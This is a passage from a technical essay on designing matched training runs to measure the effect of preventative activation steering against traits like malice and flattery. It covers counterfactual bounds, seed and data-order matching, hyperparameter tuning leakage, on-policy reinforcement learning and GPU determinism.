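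The flipping case has a counterpart in online experiments. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) imagines a test in which 50% of users click under both the old and new versions of a site. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made every user who hadn't been clicking start and every user who had been clicking stop. No amount of data from such a test can distinguish these possibilities, but the two click rates do limit how many users could have switched in each direction.

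For a training example, call a run bad if its malice score exceeds some threshold, and suppose that 60% of untreated runs and 20% of treated runs are bad. Let h be the share of training randomness for which the untreated run is good and the treated run is bad, so that the intervention made the run bad. The totals then determine every other entry:

| | Untreated good | Untreated bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
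| Treated good | 40% − h | 40% + h | 80% |
| Treated bad | h | 20% − h | 20% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

No entry can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 20%, and the share of runs that the intervention rescued, 40% + h, lies between 40% and 60%. Training more unpaired runs won't narrow these ranges, because we calculated them as if we knew both rates exactly. Kallus proves that bounds of this kind are the tightest possible, and Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, derive the same bounds for patients who recover or don't.

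The table also bears on the claim that a particular model lacks the trait *because* of the steering. Of the treated runs, 80% came out good, and between 40 and 60 of those 80 percentage points are runs that would have been bad without steering. If we know nothing else about a good treated run, the probability that it is good because of steering is therefore between 50% and 75%, even though steering cut the rate of bad runs by two thirds.

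Further assumptions can narrow the range, such as the limits that Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) place on the correlation between the two potential outcomes in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*. It might be reasonable to assume that a seed which turns out badly without steering is, if anything, more likely than others to turn out badly with it. The correlation is then at least zero, and h is at most 20% × 40%, or 8%. The share rescued lies between 40% and 48%, and the probability that steering made the difference for a good treated model lies between 50% and 60%. We can't confirm this assumption from the two rates, and the flipping case violates it.

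The range narrows to a single value when one group always has the same outcome. In the earlier example every untreated run scored 50, so we know without pairing runs that steering worsened half of them and improved the other half. Dawid and Senn call such certainty most unusual, which is surely true in medicine, but it may be less unusual in fine-tuning, where researchers often choose a dataset because it reliably teaches the trait. If every untreated run comes out malicious, a harmless steered model would have been malicious without steering, whichever untreated run we compare it with.

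None of this requires a threshold. Kallus and *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) give corresponding bounds for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as trait scores. But someone who can train models can do better than bounds by training a treated and an untreated run from each of many values of s and counting how many pairs fall into each cell.

### Which randomness counts as the same

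The counts depend on what the two runs in a pair share. Suppose the vector has no effect and data order alone decides whether a run is bad, with half of all orders producing a bad run. If the two runs in each pair share their data order, they always agree, and the experimenter finds no run harmed and none rescued. If they share only their starting weights and each gets a fresh data order, they disagree half the time, so the vector appears to harm a quarter of the runs and rescue another quarter. In both cases, the rate of bad runs is 50% with and without the vector.

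In the image experiments that split into clusters, every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the batching of the data varied. Matching those runs on starting weights would not have reduced the variation between them.

To define a single-run effect, we have to list what s contains. If the list leaves out data order, Y(1, s) and Y(0, s) are no longer single numbers, and we can only define the mean effect for these starting weights. That mean is a sensible estimand, between a single-run effect and the average effect, but it doesn't describe one run.

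*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dependence in trained models. A language model picks each token partly at random, and the paper compares models that share their random numbers with models that draw them independently. Sharing changes which answers are compared with each other but not each model's distribution of answers, so the difference in average score between two models stays the same. The rate at which one model's answers beat another's can change, and with more than two models, so can the ranking by these win rates. The share of runs that an intervention harms is much like a win rate, in that it depends on how the runs are paired.

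Sharing every random number may not settle what "the same" means, because the outcome also depends on how the program uses them. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) gives an example with four outcomes, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. A program can choose among them by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into stretches of those lengths and seeing where a random number lands. The number 0.4 gives outcome 2. If an intervention changes the probabilities to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the same number gives outcome 3. If the stretches were instead in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the number 0.4 would still give outcome 2 before the intervention, but outcome 4 after it. Each outcome has the same probability under both programs, so data on outcomes can't show which program is right.

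*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about whole passages of generated text. The experimenter therefore has to choose a sampler by convention. Some researchers choose one with counterfactual stability, which roughly means that the outcome can switch from A to B only if the intervention multiplied B's probability by a larger factor than A's. Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, prefer whichever sampler does best on a stated criterion, such as giving the least variable estimates of the effect.

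How much this matters for activation interventions depends on the kind of training. In fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, the vector doesn't change the probability of any data order or dropout pattern, so the obvious choice is to use the same ones in both runs. In reinforcement learning, the vector changes the probabilities of the answers the model generates and trains on from the first step, so what counts as the same randomness in the untreated run depends on the sampler.

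### Is the single-run effect worth knowing?

Dawid and Senn would rather do without individual effects. In their view, asking what would have happened to this patient under the other treatment makes sense only if the present state of the world fully determines the future, and even then nobody has enough information to use the answer. Their practical objection is that a doctor who wants as many recoveries as possible should give each patient the treatment with the higher recovery rate for similar patients, and any rule that sometimes does otherwise will lead to fewer recoveries. The same reasoning applies to a lab choosing a recipe for its next model. Steering lowers the risk of a bad run from 60% to 20%, so the lab should steer whether h is 0 or 20%.

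Kallus still wants to know what share of individuals a change harms, partly out of fairness to them. That reason doesn't carry over very well to training runs, because a patient harmed by a treatment has a complaint even if the treatment helps most people, whereas nobody is wronged if the run with seed 12 would have gone better without the vector.

The philosophical objection is also weaker for training runs. Dawid and Senn make an exception for systems that are fully deterministic and completely understood. Nobody understands training well enough to predict its outcome, but it is deterministic once all its randomness is fixed, and running it with and without the intervention makes prediction unnecessary. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) formally treats individual outcomes as fixed quantities only under an assumption of determinism, and as random variables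 otherwise. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, similarly separates probabilities that reflect real nondeterminism from those that reflect our ignorance of a deterministic mechanism. Uncertainty about a seed's result reflects ignorance, since we don't know the result until we run the seed, but it is the same every time if all other randomness is fixed. Variation in the timing of parallel hardware is, for practical purposes, real nondeterminism, and unless the experimenter suppresses it, even a fully specified seed leaves a spread of possible effects.

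A claim about one run can also be useful, because people deploy particular models and an auditor may want to know why one of them behaves as it does. Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe runs with shared randomness as possible worlds in which everything is equal except the model. They argue that this justifies attributing any difference in score to the model. By the same reasoning, if two training runs differ only in the vector, the vector caused any other difference between them.

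The more serious worry, I think it is fair to say of any such pair, is fragility rather than metaphysics.

Suppose that swapping two examples in one batch would have turned the untreated run from bad to good. "Steering saved this model" is then true for one data order but false for a nearly identical one, and the result depends as much on that batch as on the vector. An experimenter can check for this by repeating both runs several times with small incidental changes, such as swapping a few examples. If the untreated model turns out malicious in nineteen of twenty repeats and the steered model in none, it is reasonable to say that the model is harmless because of the steering. If the untreated model turns out malicious in only eleven of the twenty, the vector still caused the difference between the original two runs, but a slightly different pair might well have shown no difference.

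## Building the untreated run with the same data, initialization and optimizer

In principle, we can build the untreated run by rerunning the training program with only one change, setting the steering strength to zero. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tune three chat models on data that teach either sycophancy (flattering agreement) or hallucination (invented facts), at steering strengths from 0 to 3, and the run at strength 0 is their untreated run. In other work, the treated and untreated runs may come from different scripts, months or research groups, in which case other things change along with the steering vector.

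The two runs should have the same values for everything the vector can't influence, such as the examples, the starting weights and the random draws. Anything the vector can influence should follow the same rule in both runs, but the values may differ. For example, the Adam optimizer scales each update using a running average of past squared gradients. Steering changes the gradients and therefore the scaling, so an experimenter who forced the untreated run's step sizes on the steered run would leave out part of steering's effect.

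### Examples, order and loss mask

Using the wrong dataset for the untreated run can reverse the sign of the measured effect. Tang and colleagues measured how often their models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 61.0% of them after unsteered training on the hallucination data and 22.0% after training with the vector at strength 3, so steering lowered compliance by 39 points. The same model complied with 8.2% after unsteered training on the sycophancy data. Using that run as the control would make hallucination steering appear to raise compliance by about 14 points.

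Both runs should see the examples in the same order and batches. A common mistake is to have the treated script draw an extra random number before shuffling the data, which changes every later draw. The average effect estimate stays unbiased, but the difference within a pair is no longer a single-run effect. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend saving the example identifiers at every step, along with a short checksum for each pass, so anyone can confirm that the sequences match.

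Batch size can also bias the average. Penalizing latents requires a frozen copy of the model in memory. If an experimenter makes room for it by halving the treated run's batch size, the number of updates per pass through the data doubles. The treated model may then learn more of everything, including the unwanted trait, which would make the penalty look weaker than it is.

The loss mask determines which tokens count towards the loss. Grant and colleagues train on every token, including the user's question. Earlier researchers tested inoculation prompting with the OpenAI fine-tuning service, which trains only on the answer. Grant and colleagues found that training on every token makes inoculation prompts suppress other traits in the data more strongly. If the treated and untreated runs used different masks, the experimenter would attribute the effect of the mask to the prompts.

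### Weights, optimizer and schedule

The starting weights can determine almost the whole result. Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompts lowered malice by 60 points relative to untreated training when both runs started from the original chat model, but by only 0.7 points when they started from a model already fine-tuned on the same malicious data. Steering lowered malice by 58 and 61 points, respectively. To save compute, an experimenter might train the untreated model first and then continue from it with the vector on. The resulting model has had twice the training, so the untreated model must also be trained for the same number of additional steps, without the vector, to serve as its control.

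A low-rank adapter also needs starting values. One of its two matrices usually starts at zero, so the adapted model initially computes exactly what the original does, whatever the seed. The other matrix starts with random values, which influence the first updates. If the script creates the adapter before setting the seed, the two runs have the same data order but different initializations, and the difference between them is again not a single-run effect.

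Optimizer state is mostly a problem when an experimenter switches the vector on partway through training. If the treated run reloads saved weights at that point while the untreated run continues without a break, the treated run loses Adam's running averages unless the script saved them too. Any resulting change in learning will then look like an effect of the vector. The disruption can last a long time, because an average with a decay rate of 0.999 has a half-life of about 693 steps, which is longer than many fine-tuning runs. Both runs should reload the same full state.

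The learning-rate schedule usually depends on the planned number of steps. Under a linear decay over 600 steps, the rate at step 200 is still two thirds of its peak, while in a run planned for 200 steps it has reached zero. The sum of the learning rates over those 200 steps is also two thirds larger in the longer run. An intermediate checkpoint from a long untreated run is therefore a poor control for a short steered run. It will probably show more of the trait than a 200-step untreated run would, which makes steering look more effective.

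### Checkpoint and evaluation

When researchers save several checkpoints, the simplest rule is to choose the last step in advance and use it for both models. If they instead pick the steered model's least malicious checkpoint and the untreated model's last one, they are probably comparing an early model with a late one, which favors steering because malice tends to rise during training. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss doesn't solve this if they measure the steered model's loss with the vector on and the untreated model's loss without it.

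At evaluation, both models get the same questions, system prompt, sampling temperature and length limit. The usual mistake is to reuse an old score for the untreated model. If the answers are scored by a hosted model that has since become ten points more lenient, steering appears ten points more effective than it is. Scoring both models' answers together, in shuffled order, avoids this.

### Equal steps, equal loss or equal skill

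Training both models for the same number of steps shows what this recipe would have produced without the vector. Some experimenters prefer to stop both runs at the same training loss, reasoning that the models have then fitted the data equally well, but this can shorten or lengthen the steered run because the vector is part of the computation that produces the loss. In the one-parameter example, the vector made the steered run stop early. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, vectors strong enough to prevent malice could raise the loss, so a steered run might need more steps.

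Matching on skill has a similar problem, which is clearest when an experimenter discards runs that failed to learn the task. Suppose half of all seeds learn quickly and half slowly, and the vector lowers skill by 15 points without changing the trait at all:

| | Skill, untreated | Skill, steered | Trait, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast seeds | 90 | 75 | 80 |
| Slow seeds | 70 | 55 | 40 |

If the experimenter keeps only runs with a skill of at least 70, both kinds of untreated run meet the cutoff, with an average trait score of 60. Of the steered runs, only the fast ones meet it, and they average 80. The vector therefore appears to raise the trait by 20 points, although its true effect is zero. Excluding incoherent answers before scoring carries the same risk, because steering can change which answers are coherent.

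Comparing the runs at equal skill is still useful for finding out how much of the trait comes with a given amount of skill, which is a separate question. In Grant and colleagues' capital-letters experiment, for example, the steered model scored 37.5 for malice and wrote about half its text in capitals. If an early untreated checkpoint that wrote half its text in capitals also scored about 40, the vector would have done little more than slow down learning. If that checkpoint scored 80, the vector would have selectively suppressed malice. Plotting the trait against the skill at several checkpoints of both runs would show which explanation is closer to the truth, but it would not measure the average effect at step T.

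### Tuning the layer and the strength

A steered run has at least two settings that the untreated run lacks, the layer and the strength. Choosing them using the same runs that the study reports inflates the measured effect. Suppose the vector has no effect at any strength, and malice scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. If an experimenter trains one model at each of 12 strengths and reports the lowest score, that score will be about 16 points below the true mean on average. Averaging four runs at each strength before choosing the lowest still leaves a gap of about 8 points.

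Tang and colleagues trained one model at each of 12 nonzero strengths. In the Llama experiment on hallucination, compliance with harmful requests was lowest at strength 2.25, at 14.5%, then rose to 22.0% at strength 3. They reported a 39-point fall from strength 0 to strength 3. The fall from strength 0 to strength 2.25 was larger, at 46.5 points, but with only one run at each strength, we can't tell whether the dip at 2.25 is real.

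Overfitting of this kind can be severe in reinforcement learning. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tuned agents with several search tools and tested the chosen settings on ten new seeds. On Acrobot, a simulated swinging task in which lower scores are better, one tool's settings averaged 70.6 on the seed used for tuning and 341.3 on the new seeds. With five tuning seeds, the gap remained, with scores of 79.3 and 465.1. Eimer and colleagues call it unfair to report a new method's results on tuning seeds and its baselines' results on new seeds.

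Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) are less worried about tuning on the test set. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, they trained 36,000 image and language models and compared settings chosen on the test data with settings chosen on separate validation data. On the two image benchmarks, both methods chose the same setting more than 40% of the time. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main results, the average inflation from tuning on the test data was smaller than one standard deviation between runs. The ranking of models hardly changed when they tuned every model on the test data.

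This is only partly reassuring for steering. An inflation of half a standard deviation is smaller than the noise in one run, but averaging 30 runs reduces the noise to 0.18 standard deviations without reducing the inflation. Fregonara and colleagues also acknowledge that comparing a model tuned on test data with one tuned on validation data favors the model tuned on test data. In a steering study, only the treated runs have a layer and a strength to tune, so the inflation doesn't cancel.

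The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of seeds and report results from others, with new runs for both the treated and untreated conditions. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tunes on 4 seeds and reports on 10 new ones. Tuning on few seeds then no longer biases the results, though it can lead to a poor choice of settings. In simulations for *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), conclusions varied more when settings were chosen using three seeds than using a hundred.

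The evaluation questions should also be separate from those used for tuning. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered already trained models and chose the steering strength on half of their questions. They repeated the split with different seeds and combined the strengths chosen across the splits, so 18 to 22 of the 150 test questions in each split were also used for tuning in another. They disclosed the overlap but did not measure its effect. A single split, fixed before any tuning, would have prevented the overlap.

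For the learning counterfactual, settings that both runs share, such as the learning rate, must have the same value in both, even if the untreated model would have done better with another. It is safest to fix the learning rate before tuning the vector. Eimer and colleagues instead want every method to have the same tuning budget, which makes sense for finding out whether the best steered recipe beats the best unsteered one.

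### A vector taken from a finished untreated run

Grant and colleagues' evil vector exists before either run begins, but Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning requires a finished run of ordinary fine-tuning to find its directions. The treatment is then to train a model without intervention (the donor), extract the directions, choose among them, and train again with the chosen ones ablated. The untreated outcome is still ordinary fine-tuning, because none of the donor's weights end up in the final model, but the treated outcome also depends on the randomness in the donor's training.

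If the donor is also the untreated run in a pair, the directions may capture quirks of that seed, such as how the model learned the trait. The treated run shares those quirks, so the ablation may work better on it than on a new seed. Taking the donor from a seed outside the reported ones avoids this.

Researchers must also decide whether their claim is about these particular directions or about the pipeline that produces them. Suppose outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 10 between training seeds and 8 between donors. If ten treated runs all use one donor, their mean estimates the pipeline's average outcome with a standard error of √(8² + 10²/10), or 8.6, and more training seeds can never bring it below 8. Using a new donor for each run lowers the standard error to 4.0 but requires ten extra training runs. An experimenter with only one donor can still make a sound claim about the directions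 it produced.

### When the model generates its own training data

In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it has just generated. "The same data" can then mean that both models learn from one recorded set of answers, or that they use the same rule for generating answers. Under the same rule, both runs use the same prompts, reward function and number of samples, but each model learns from its own answers.

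Suppose a model flatters the user in one answer out of ten, and the reward is 1 for flattery and 0 otherwise. In a standard policy-gradient update, each rewarded answer raises the model's log-odds of flattery by η(1 − p), where p is the current probability of flattery and η the learning rate, and the other answers change nothing. A steering vector raises p from 0.1 to 0.5 during training. With η = 0.1, the expected changes from the first ten answers are:

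| Run | Flattering answers | Change from each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Steered, on the untreated model's answers | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Steered, on its own answers | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

When the training data are fixed, steering reduces what the model learns by 0.04. When the rule for generating data is fixed instead, steering increases what the model learns by 0.16, because the steered model produces five times as many answers that earn the reward. The claim that steering during reinforcement learning prevents flattery is about the second comparison, since the untreated model would have generated its own answers. The fixed-data comparison helps explain the 0.16 increase, because it shows that learning differently from the same answers contributes −0.04 and having different answers to learn from contributes the other +0.20.

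Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, analyzes this distinction for a single training interaction, such as one action and its reward. In a *replay*, we change how much the learner updates on that interaction and then feed it the recorded later data. In an *intervention*, we make the same change but let the learner collect new data. For small changes, Rege proves that

effect of intervention = expected effect in replay + effect of the shift in later data

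With a fixed dataset, the last term is zero. Otherwise, it can be large enough to reverse the sign, as Rege proves for a problem with two actions and two rounds. Even replay results for every possible data sequence don't determine this term, because they don't show how the data source responds to a changed learner.

Rege identifies a case in which recorded data are enough. If the learner affects later data only through its choice of actions, and we know the probabilities of those choices, we can reweight the recorded data by how much more likely each sequence would be under the changed learner. This works only if the original learner could have produced every sequence that the changed learner could. Fine-tuning with fixed prompts and a fixed reward function comes close to this case. But each weight is a product over all later steps, so when the run is long, a few sequences may dominate the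 estimate. An experimenter who has the training program can run it again instead.

Rege also shows that replay and intervention nearly agree when the learning rate η is small and no action is close to certain or impossible, because their difference shrinks with η². This doesn't carry over to steering, because a vector changes the model's answers immediately, whereas reweighting one interaction changes later data only through a small change in the weights. In the flattery example, the effects measured by replay and intervention are both proportional to η, so they have opposite signs however small η is.

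An experimenter could also switch the vector off while the model generates answers and on only while it computes the update. The treated run would then start with the same answers as the untreated run and diverge only as its weights changed. This is a different treatment from keeping the vector on throughout, so a study should specify which one it used.

### A specification for one steering study

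Consider a hypothetical study in which a chat model learns from customer-service conversations whose agents solve problems but also flatter the customer. The researchers want to know whether preventative steering reduces the flattery. Their specification, written before they train the reported models, could look like this:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average effect over seeds on the flattery score (0 to 100), steered minus unsteered, after 600 steps |
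| Treatment | One flattery vector, added at every token position after one block, from step 1 to step 600 |
| Source of the vector | The starting model, before fine-tuning; the claim covers this vector only |
| Examples | The same 4,800 conversations, with a checksum of the file |
| Order | Batches of 16, two passes; each pair reuses a saved list of example identifiers |
| Starting weights | The same chat model; each pair shares one set of initial adapter values |
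| Optimizer | AdamW with the same settings; running averages start at zero |
| Learning rate | Chosen beforehand on unsteered runs; 30 steps of warm-up, then linear decay to zero at step 600 |
| Loss mask | Tokens of the agent's replies only |
| Stopping and checkpoint | Step 600 for every run, with no selection |
| Tuning | 3 layers × 4 strengths on seeds 1 to 4, plus 4 unsteered runs: 52 runs in all |
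| Selection rule | Lowest flattery among settings that solve at least 95% as many problems as the unsteered runs |
| Reported runs | Seeds 101 to 110, one steered and one unsteered run each: 20 new runs |
| Evaluation | Vector off; same system prompt; 100 questions not used in tuning, 10 answers to each at temperature 1 |
| Scoring | One version of the judge, with answers from both groups in shuffled order |
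| Other outcomes | Share of problems solved; share of incoherent answers |
| Exclusions | None; runs that learn little and answers that make no sense stay in the main analysis |

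## Keeping two runs identical except for the intervention

The specification for the flattery study fixes the data, the starting weights and the settings, but not the hardware and software that do the arithmetic. Running even the unsteered program twice from one seed can produce two different models, because the seed fixes only the pseudorandom draws. This execution nondeterminism usually starts in the last digits of a few gradients, but training can amplify it into a noticeably different model. An experimenter may then mistakenly attribute the difference to the vector.

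### Why one seed can give two models

Computers round after almost every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives 0, because rounding loses the small number. Subtracting 10⁸ from itself first and then adding 10⁻⁶ gives 10⁻⁶.

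Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among many units that work in parallel. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information across tokens. In its backward pass, each unit computes part of a gradient and adds it to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order in which the units finish varies from run to run, so the total can vary too.

The choice of kernel, the program that performs one operation on the GPU, can also change the result. Some software times several kernels for the same operation and keeps the fastest. According to *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the documentation for the training library PyTorch, noise in these timings can change which kernel it picks, even on the same machine.

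The number of GPUs matters because it determines where the program splits its sums. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps in a 4-bit number format, switching between one, two and four GPUs every 40 steps. With ordinary rounding, the loss first differed from that of an uninterrupted one-GPU run at step 41, right after the first switch, and the gap later reached 4.2%. A control run that stopped and resumed on the same single GPU matched exactly, so the interruptions weren't the cause. Losses on AMD and NVIDIA hardware differed from the first step. However, 4-bit formats are unusually sensitive. Going from two GPUs to four changed 18 times as many of the model's predicted tokens in 4-bit as in a common 16-bit format.

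An activation intervention can accidentally cause such a change. An experimenter might use four GPUs for the treated run, to fit the frozen copy that a latent penalty needs, but only two for the untreated run. Even a plain steering vector adds an operation, which may lead the software to choose different kernels for the operations around it. This is another reason to build the untreated run by setting the strength to zero. Adding 0 × v leaves every activation unchanged but keeps the same operations in the same order, as long as the script doesn't skip the addition when the strength is zero.

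### Random draws that shift later ones

Two runs with the same seed can still make very few of the same random choices, because each part of the program normally takes the next number in the seed's sequence. Suppose the sequence begins 0.42, 0.17, 0.88, 0.05, and the untreated run uses the first three numbers for dropout. If the treated run first draws a number to choose a layer for the vector, it uses 0.17, 0.88 and 0.05 for dropout instead, and every later draw is also off by one place.

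An intervention can draw extra random numbers even when the script doesn't show it. A latent penalty passes each batch through the frozen copy as well as the model in training, and if dropout is still active in the copy, that extra pass draws random numbers at every step. In reinforcement learning, a steered model that writes a longer answer draws more random numbers to pick its tokens, which changes the ones used for every later answer.

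Separate random number generators keep one part of a program from changing the random draws in another. PyTorch lets the data loader have its own generator, so draws elsewhere in the program can't change the order of the examples. In *megatron datasets*, NVIDIA's guide to writing datasets for its training software, a dataset creates a new generator from the epoch number whenever it needs random effects. The same idea works for generated answers. If the program seeds a new generator from the run's seed, the step and the position of the prompt, a long answer to one prompt can't change the random draws for the next.

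### What bit-identical training requires

AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes seeded runs, which only require fixed seeds and cost little, from bitwise-deterministic ones. A single-run effect calls for the bitwise kind. The main requirements are:

| Source of difference | What both runs need |
|---|---|
| Random draws | Seeds for Python, NumPy and PyTorch, which keep separate generators; further generators for the data and the intervention |
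| Order of additions within a GPU | Deterministic kernels, especially in the backward pass of attention |
| Choice of kernel | No timing contests between kernels |
| Order of additions between GPUs | The same number of GPUs, the same division of work and a fixed method of combining partial sums |
| Rounding rules | The same GPU model, number format and software versions |
| Uninitialized memory | A known value in memory that the program reads before writing to it |

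Some of these settings are easy to get wrong. PyTorch's switch for deterministic algorithms has an optional mode that warns about violations instead of stopping the program. In that mode, the faster attention kernels print one warning and then run their nondeterministic code. For training on many GPUs, NVIDIA's *bridge.recipes.utils.determinism utils* lists three environment variables that the experimenter must set in addition to the model's own flags. One of them fixes the algorithm the GPUs use to combine their results.

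Reinforcement learning also needs deterministic generation. vLLM's *Reproducibility* describes combining deterministic training with *batch-invariant* generation, in which a model's answer to a prompt doesn't depend on which other prompts it processes at the same time. Repeatable generation isn't necessarily batch-invariant. Rhyner and colleagues had a model answer 32 questions by always choosing the likeliest token. With deterministic 16-bit arithmetic, the model repeated its answers exactly when it processed the questions one by one on a single GPU. But 3 of the 32 answers changed when it processed the questions in groups of four, and 7 changed when the groups also ran on four GPUs. Steered and unsteered models finish their answers at different times, so a program that replaces each finished prompt with a new one will group the prompts differently in the two runs.

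Estimates of how much deterministic computation slows training vary widely. Qiang and colleagues found that the deterministic backward pass in FlashAttention-3, a popular attention kernel, processed up to 37.9% less data per second than the default. Their own scheduling made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast. Attention is only part of a training step, and Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2% for one complete deterministic system. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead for deterministic, batch-invariant kernels.

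Getting identical results across different hardware slows training far more. Rhyner and colleagues' method computes sums exactly, so the order of addition no longer matters, but a training step on larger inputs takes 12% to 60% longer. An earlier system that replays training on other hardware takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training. A steering study can avoid this slowdown by running each pair on the same kind of machine.

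### Checking that the runs match

The simplest check is to hash the weights. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file almost certainly changes the string. If an intervention begins at step 200, both runs should have the same hash after step 199. *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) used this check on eight seeds with four runs each. The four runs of a seed always had the same hash, even across two machines, while different seeds had different hashes. The optimizer's running averages and the state of the random generators are worth hashing too, since two runs with equal weights can still diverge at the next step if either differs.

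Comparing loss curves is a poor way to check that two runs match. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues argue in *OpGuard* that losses and gradient norms are noisy and dilute small errors among millions of operations, so the team compares runs bit by bit instead. In Speck and Shepard's runs, for example, the training losses of the treated and untreated runs differed by only about 0.00007 ten steps after the treated runs received different data, and by about 0.01 some ninety steps later.

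A hash taken before the intervention can't show that training stays deterministic afterwards. Most steering studies apply the vector from the first step, so the hash confirms only that the runs started from the same weights. The experimenter should therefore also train an untreated run twice and compare the final hashes. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) used this check to confirm that its program produced identical networks when nothing was changed.

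It is best to do one run with the treated script at strength zero and the other with the ordinary script. If the final hashes agree, the treated script makes no extra random draws and its added code doesn't change the arithmetic. If they disagree, hashes saved every few steps will show roughly when the runs diverged. A nonzero vector might still trigger a nondeterministic operation that a zero vector doesn't, so it is worth repeating one treated run as well.

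### How far a tiny difference grows

In the one-parameter model, small differences between two runs shrink, so weights that start 0.001 apart are only about 0.0001 apart after twenty steps. In real networks, small differences often grow.

Kwok and colleagues measured this with what they call a spawn-and-perturb experiment:

1. Train a network to step t.
2. Copy it and add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy.
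3. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same random changes to the images, and deterministic arithmetic.
4. Compare the finished networks.

Earlier researchers also copied a network partway through training, but then trained the copies on different batches. Kwok and colleagues used a single perturbation and no other noise, so they could control both its size and its timing.

One of their measures is the loss barrier. It is the largest amount by which the loss of any network on the straight line between the two sets of weights exceeds what one would expect from the losses at the two ends. A barrier near zero suggests that both networks lie in the same valley of the loss function, while a high barrier suggests that training took them to different valleys.

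In a small image classifier, changing a single weight at initialization was enough to produce a barrier, even though the change was well below the noise that hardware normally adds. By about step 125 of 25,000, or 0.5% of training, the same perturbations produced much lower barriers. After the halfway point, only a perturbation about a tenth the size of the initial weights still produced one. A longer learning-rate warm-up made training more stable but didn't remove the sensitivity at the start.

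Steering studies usually start from a pre-trained model, which Kwok and colleagues found to be far more stable. They pre-trained an image network on one dataset, fine-tuned it on another, and perturbed it near the start of fine-tuning. Perturbations of 0.001% and 1% of the initialization scale both left a barrier of 0.00, but the final weights ended up 39.4 apart after the smaller perturbation and 40.4 apart after the larger one. Since a perturbation a thousand times as large produced nearly the same distance, we can infer very little from the distance about what caused it.

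More pre-training didn't always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned some of the BERT models from *The MultiBERTs* on several language tasks, and on two of those tasks the checkpoint with the most pre-training had the highest barriers. Longer pre-training could also make OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, less stable when they fine-tuned it on math problems. An image transformer that had already been through an extra round of fine-tuning had barriers about ten times as high as a version that hadn't.

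A chat model fine-tuned for a steering study has usually already had a lot of pre-training and at least one round of fine-tuning, so it would be unwise to assume stability. Low barriers between runs wouldn't show that a malice score is stable, because Kwok and colleagues note that networks with no barrier between them can still treat individual examples differently. The score depends on answers to perhaps twenty questions, so its stability has to be measured directly.

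### A matched experiment with one changed row

Speck and Shepard ran the most careful matched comparison, although they changed a training example rather than the activations. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), one for each combination of eight seeds and four conditions, from random weights on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. The four runs with the same seed were bit-identical up to step 199 of 9,536. At step 200, they replaced one row of the 256-row batch in three of the four runs.

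The replacement row had 1,024 tokens, including a 194-token passage that varied by condition. One passage described Jimmie Nicol, a real drummer who briefly stood in for Ringo Starr in the Beatles. Another described Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist. Speck and Shepard matched these two passages so that they changed the gradient of the whole batch by almost the same amount. The third passage was random characters. The fourth run kept its original row and was the untreated run for that seed.

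Before training the models, Speck and Shepard chose their main outcome, the loss barrier between each treated run and its untreated counterpart. They also decided to test only one comparison, invented against real, and found no detectable difference. The measurements of learning described next were exploratory.

Fifty steps after the change, the models had learned the passages. For each passage, Speck and Shepard compared the run that had seen it with the run that had seen the other fluent passage. Having seen the passage lowered cross-entropy by 0.039 nats per token for the invented passage and 0.044 for the real one, with a reduction in all eight seeds. A difference of 0.04 nats means the model gives the correct token about 4% more probability on average. Speck and Shepard detected no advantage for either passage by the end of training.

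The evidence that the effect faded is stronger for the invented passage. With eight seeds, the experiment could reliably detect a final advantage of 0.025 nats or more, so an effect that had stayed at 0.039 nats would probably have shown up. For the real passage, the smallest reliably detectable advantage was 0.079 nats, so an advantage of 0.044 nats could have lasted until the end undetected.

Meanwhile, the weights kept moving apart:

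| | Treated and untreated run, same seed | Two untreated runs, different seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between final weights | 235.0 | 532.9 | 44.1% |
| Loss barrier | 0.148 | 4.93 | 3.0% |

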